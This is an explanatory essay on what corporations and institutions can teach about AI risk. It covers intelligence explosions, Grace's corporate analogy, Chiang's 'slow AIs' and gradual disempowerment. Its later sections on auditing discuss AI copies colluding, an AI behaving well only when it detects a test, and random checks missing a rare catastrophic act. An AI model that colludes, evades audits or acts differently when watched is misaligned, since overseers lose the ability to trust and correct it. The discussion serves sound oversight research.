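Arbital gives a good reason to expect $k$ to be low for companies: their intelligence comes almost entirely from people, and a company can't redesign human brains. The programmers' software may help them find the next task sooner, but it doesn't let them read faster or keep more of the program in mind. Once the office runs well, there is little left to gain. According to Arbital, companies that try to improve their own thinking tend to produce bureaucracy instead. A machine might be able to change its own equivalents of memory and reasoning, so the lack of an intelligence explosion in companies is weak evidence about whether a machine would have one.

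Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who study how cities and companies grow, analysed more than 23,000 public companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. Benthall asked why a machine wouldn't have similar trouble coordinating its parts as it grew. Copies of one program might have less trouble coordinating, but nobody has tested this on a very large scale.

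The time each improvement takes also matters. Suppose a system doubles its ability every time it redesigns itself. If each redesign takes a year, the system is about 1,000 times as able after ten years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such feedback loops, shows that growth of this second kind is possible only if the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. A company that has to hire and train people can't come close to this. But AI developers also have to wait for chips and training runs, so the reply to the argument from organisations doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

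The third premise is also less certain for civilisation as a whole than for single companies. Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed, and has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial era. One participant in the discussion of Benthall's essay suggested calling the expansion of global capitalism a "corporate singularity". That expansion took centuries, which gave people time to adapt, but nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the farming era.

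### If we can live with corporations

Society has lived with powerful corporations for a long time, so perhaps it can live with powerful AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave this thought a more careful form. She took the usual argument that AI threatens human existence and rewrote it to be about corporations:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals.
2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people, because it is hard to give anything a goal that covers all that people care about.
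3. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will eventually take control of the future.

Few people believe that corporations will end human life. If the argument fails for corporations, its premises aren't enough to establish the conclusion for AI. Grace expected people to reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't clever or consistent enough to be so dangerous. In that case, she said, the argument about AI should include these differences. She wanted a better argument, and still thought existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern".

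The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each employs only a small part of it. Walmart, one of the world's largest employers, has about one person in 4,000 on its staff. A corporation's employees also want different things, and it is hard to get them to act together.

Arbital adds that a corporation is surrounded by rivals, governments and trading partners who think as fast as it does and are at least as clever. The law can also punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, its shareholders would share the benefit, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. Robert Miles points out that corporations react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

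These differences, the kind Grace asked for, make corporations a poor guide to an AI that is faster than its rivals and can copy itself. They matter less if there are many AI systems of similar strength. One reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply compared AI with soldiers. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, and a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. But no modern soldier can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. Similarly, people might use some AI systems to restrain others. The reader thought this depended on whether the systems would collude, which might be easier for copies of one program than for soldiers planning a coup.

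*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and we should expect the most powerful organisations to pose the largest risks. Including governments makes the record less reassuring, because they killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century and several of them could now destroy most of the world's large cities in a day. Our survival through about eighty years of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the risk was small, since we would have had a 45% chance of surviving even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year.

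### Corporations as the AI to worry about

Other writers think the likeness between corporations and AI shows that we are worrying about the wrong one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI in the warnings is dangerous because it pursues one goal and ignores the harm it does.
2. Corporations already behave like this.
3. So corporations are the misaligned AI we should worry about.

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017), he thought they showed what happens when people build machines that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration. He also thought that technology billionaires were projecting a fear of their own companies onto computers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, another summary of the talk, stresses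 the more modest idea that the history of corporations can be a template for thinking about AI.

That month Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, responded to Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields so that it can pick more. Chiang argued that every technology start-up already wants to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

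Chiang thinks the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

The second premise is true of some companies some of the time. Arbital accepts that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the rest of the world, but notes that even their staff might object to being turned into paperclips. A company rarely acts against the personal interests of everybody who works for it or owns it. Outsiders can also change how a company behaves. Chiang complained that Facebook offered no paid version without adverts, and concluded that it didn't want to. In 2023 its owner, Meta, introduced one in Europe under pressure from regulators, a small concession that the strawberry-picking AI would not have made.

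The conclusion doesn't follow even if corporations are as bad as Chiang believes. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander agrees with him that corporations and future superintelligences would be alike in some ways, but two similar things can both be dangerous. The source of the fear doesn't matter much either, since a burglar who worries about burglary because he knows what he would do himself can still be right to lock his door.

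Chiang's evidence may even support the people he was criticising. He found it ironic that they hoped to give AI good goals when society had failed to do this for Facebook and Amazon. But companies are slow and depend on people. If we still can't get them to serve the public, we should expect at least as much trouble with machines that are fast and don't depend on people. Chiang is more convincing about what deserved attention in 2017. The market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was already causing problems, whereas nobody had built a superintelligence.

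### Institutions that no longer need people

So far, institutions and AI have been two separate things to compare. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), considered what might happen as AI takes over the work inside institutions. Their central argument is simple:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI could replace people in many of the roles that make them necessary.
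3. So institutions would have less reason to serve people.

A government that wants 10,000 police officers to fire on a crowd has to consider how many would refuse, and that may deter it from giving the order. If it had machines that always obeyed, it would not have to worry about refusals. Similarly, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because they then earn more. It would lose much of that reason if most of its revenue came from companies staffed by machines.

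Kulveit and colleagues thought people could lose influence over companies and governments without any machine rebelling. Each company would replace its staff with AI because its competitors were doing so, and governments would do the same for similar reasons. They also feared that changes in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. For example, voters might normally ask the government to protect them from companies that no longer needed them, but by then those companies might have more influence over the government than voters did.

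Institutions also look after people for reasons besides needing them. Norway's government gets a large share of its revenue from oil and gas but still serves its citizens well, probably because the country was a stable democracy before it found oil. Governments pay pensions to people who mostly don't work. If people owned the machines and kept their votes, they might do very well. A participant in the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply pointed out that people already deal with companies and states that are cleverer than they are, and sometimes get cheated, but are much better off than in the Stone Age.

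These examples are less comforting than they look, because Norway still needs people to staff its army, courts and ministries, and pensioners rely on other people to count their votes and enforce their rights. No country has ever done without people in all these jobs, so there is no historical evidence on whether good laws would survive without them. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that the benefits of institutions might rise and then fall as the institutions become more powerful. For example, people benefit from an advert that tells them about a useful product, but not from one that nobody could resist. The argument shows that one important protection would become weaker, but people would permanently lose control only if the other protections failed too.

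### When the comparison is fair

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that anyone who draws conclusions about superintelligences from corporations, especially under the slogan "corporations are superintelligences!", may be committing the noncentral fallacy. This means putting something in a category and then expecting it to behave like a typical member, even though it isn't one. A tomato is a fruit, but that is a bad reason to put it in a fruit salad. Similarly, even if we agree to call Walmart a superintelligence, we can't use it to predict what a typical superintelligence would do.

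He also calls such arguments "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the category that suits it, and repeating the comparison doesn't settle the dispute. One side can class AI as a new sort of company, which history suggests we can regulate, while the other can class it as a new and cleverer species, which history suggests we should fear.

However, Yudkowsky makes this charge only where the differences matter to the question. Speed matters a great deal to whether governments could react in time, so corporations are a bad guide to that. It matters less to the argument about gradual disempowerment, which concerns why institutions treat people well and doesn't require AI to resemble a company.

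Someone replying to a similar objection on the AI Impacts page agreed that today's corporations are far from the most dangerous form a superintelligence could take. But corporations may still offer examples of people trying to constrain agents before they become powerful and act independently. Another commenter compared states to large computers regulated by laws, with constitutions that are supposed to keep them friendly but often fail. One question in the survey is whether a control can stay equally effective as a group becomes more intelligent, or whether we can control a group only by keeping it less capable. The history of auditing provides part of the answer.

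### What an auditor can check

The British Parliament required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900. Auditors usually know much less about a business than its directors do, but they can still catch directors who cheat. Small chances of finding a false invoice add up over many checks, as small chances of success do when many people search separately for a solution. If 1% of a company's invoices are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is the same whether the company has a million invoices or ten million, and it doesn't fall if the directors become cleverer, provided they can't guess which invoices will be checked and the auditor can recognise a false one.

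Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to have in the bank probably didn't exist. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, EY, had accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee for about three years instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about a large part of Wirecard's cash. Checking more of these documents would not have helped, because EY needed evidence that Wirecard could not influence.

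Likewise, anyone who wants to know what an AI system has done should look at records it can't alter rather than rely on its own report. In one respect AI should be easier to audit than a company, because a tester can put copies of an AI system through the same situation as often as necessary and see whether any of them cheats. An auditor can't do that with a board of directors. The results will still be misleading if the system can tell that it is being tested, just as a restaurant may clean its kitchen only when it expects an inspector.

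The threat of punishment would be harder to transfer to AI. Directors keep honest accounts partly because they fear prison, and it isn't clear what penalty would deter an AI system. Auditors also benefit because secrets are hard to keep. If fifty employees know about a fraud, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Fifty copies of one AI system might all make the same choice, in which case the chance would be only 2%.

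Random checks are also much better at finding frequent wrongdoing than a single disastrous act. If one action in a million is catastrophic, an auditor who checks 300 of the million has only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Companies can usually survive this weakness because a court can recover stolen money years later. People would have to approve irreversible actions beforehand, as banks require two signatures on a large payment, and this only helps if the people approving understand what they are approving.
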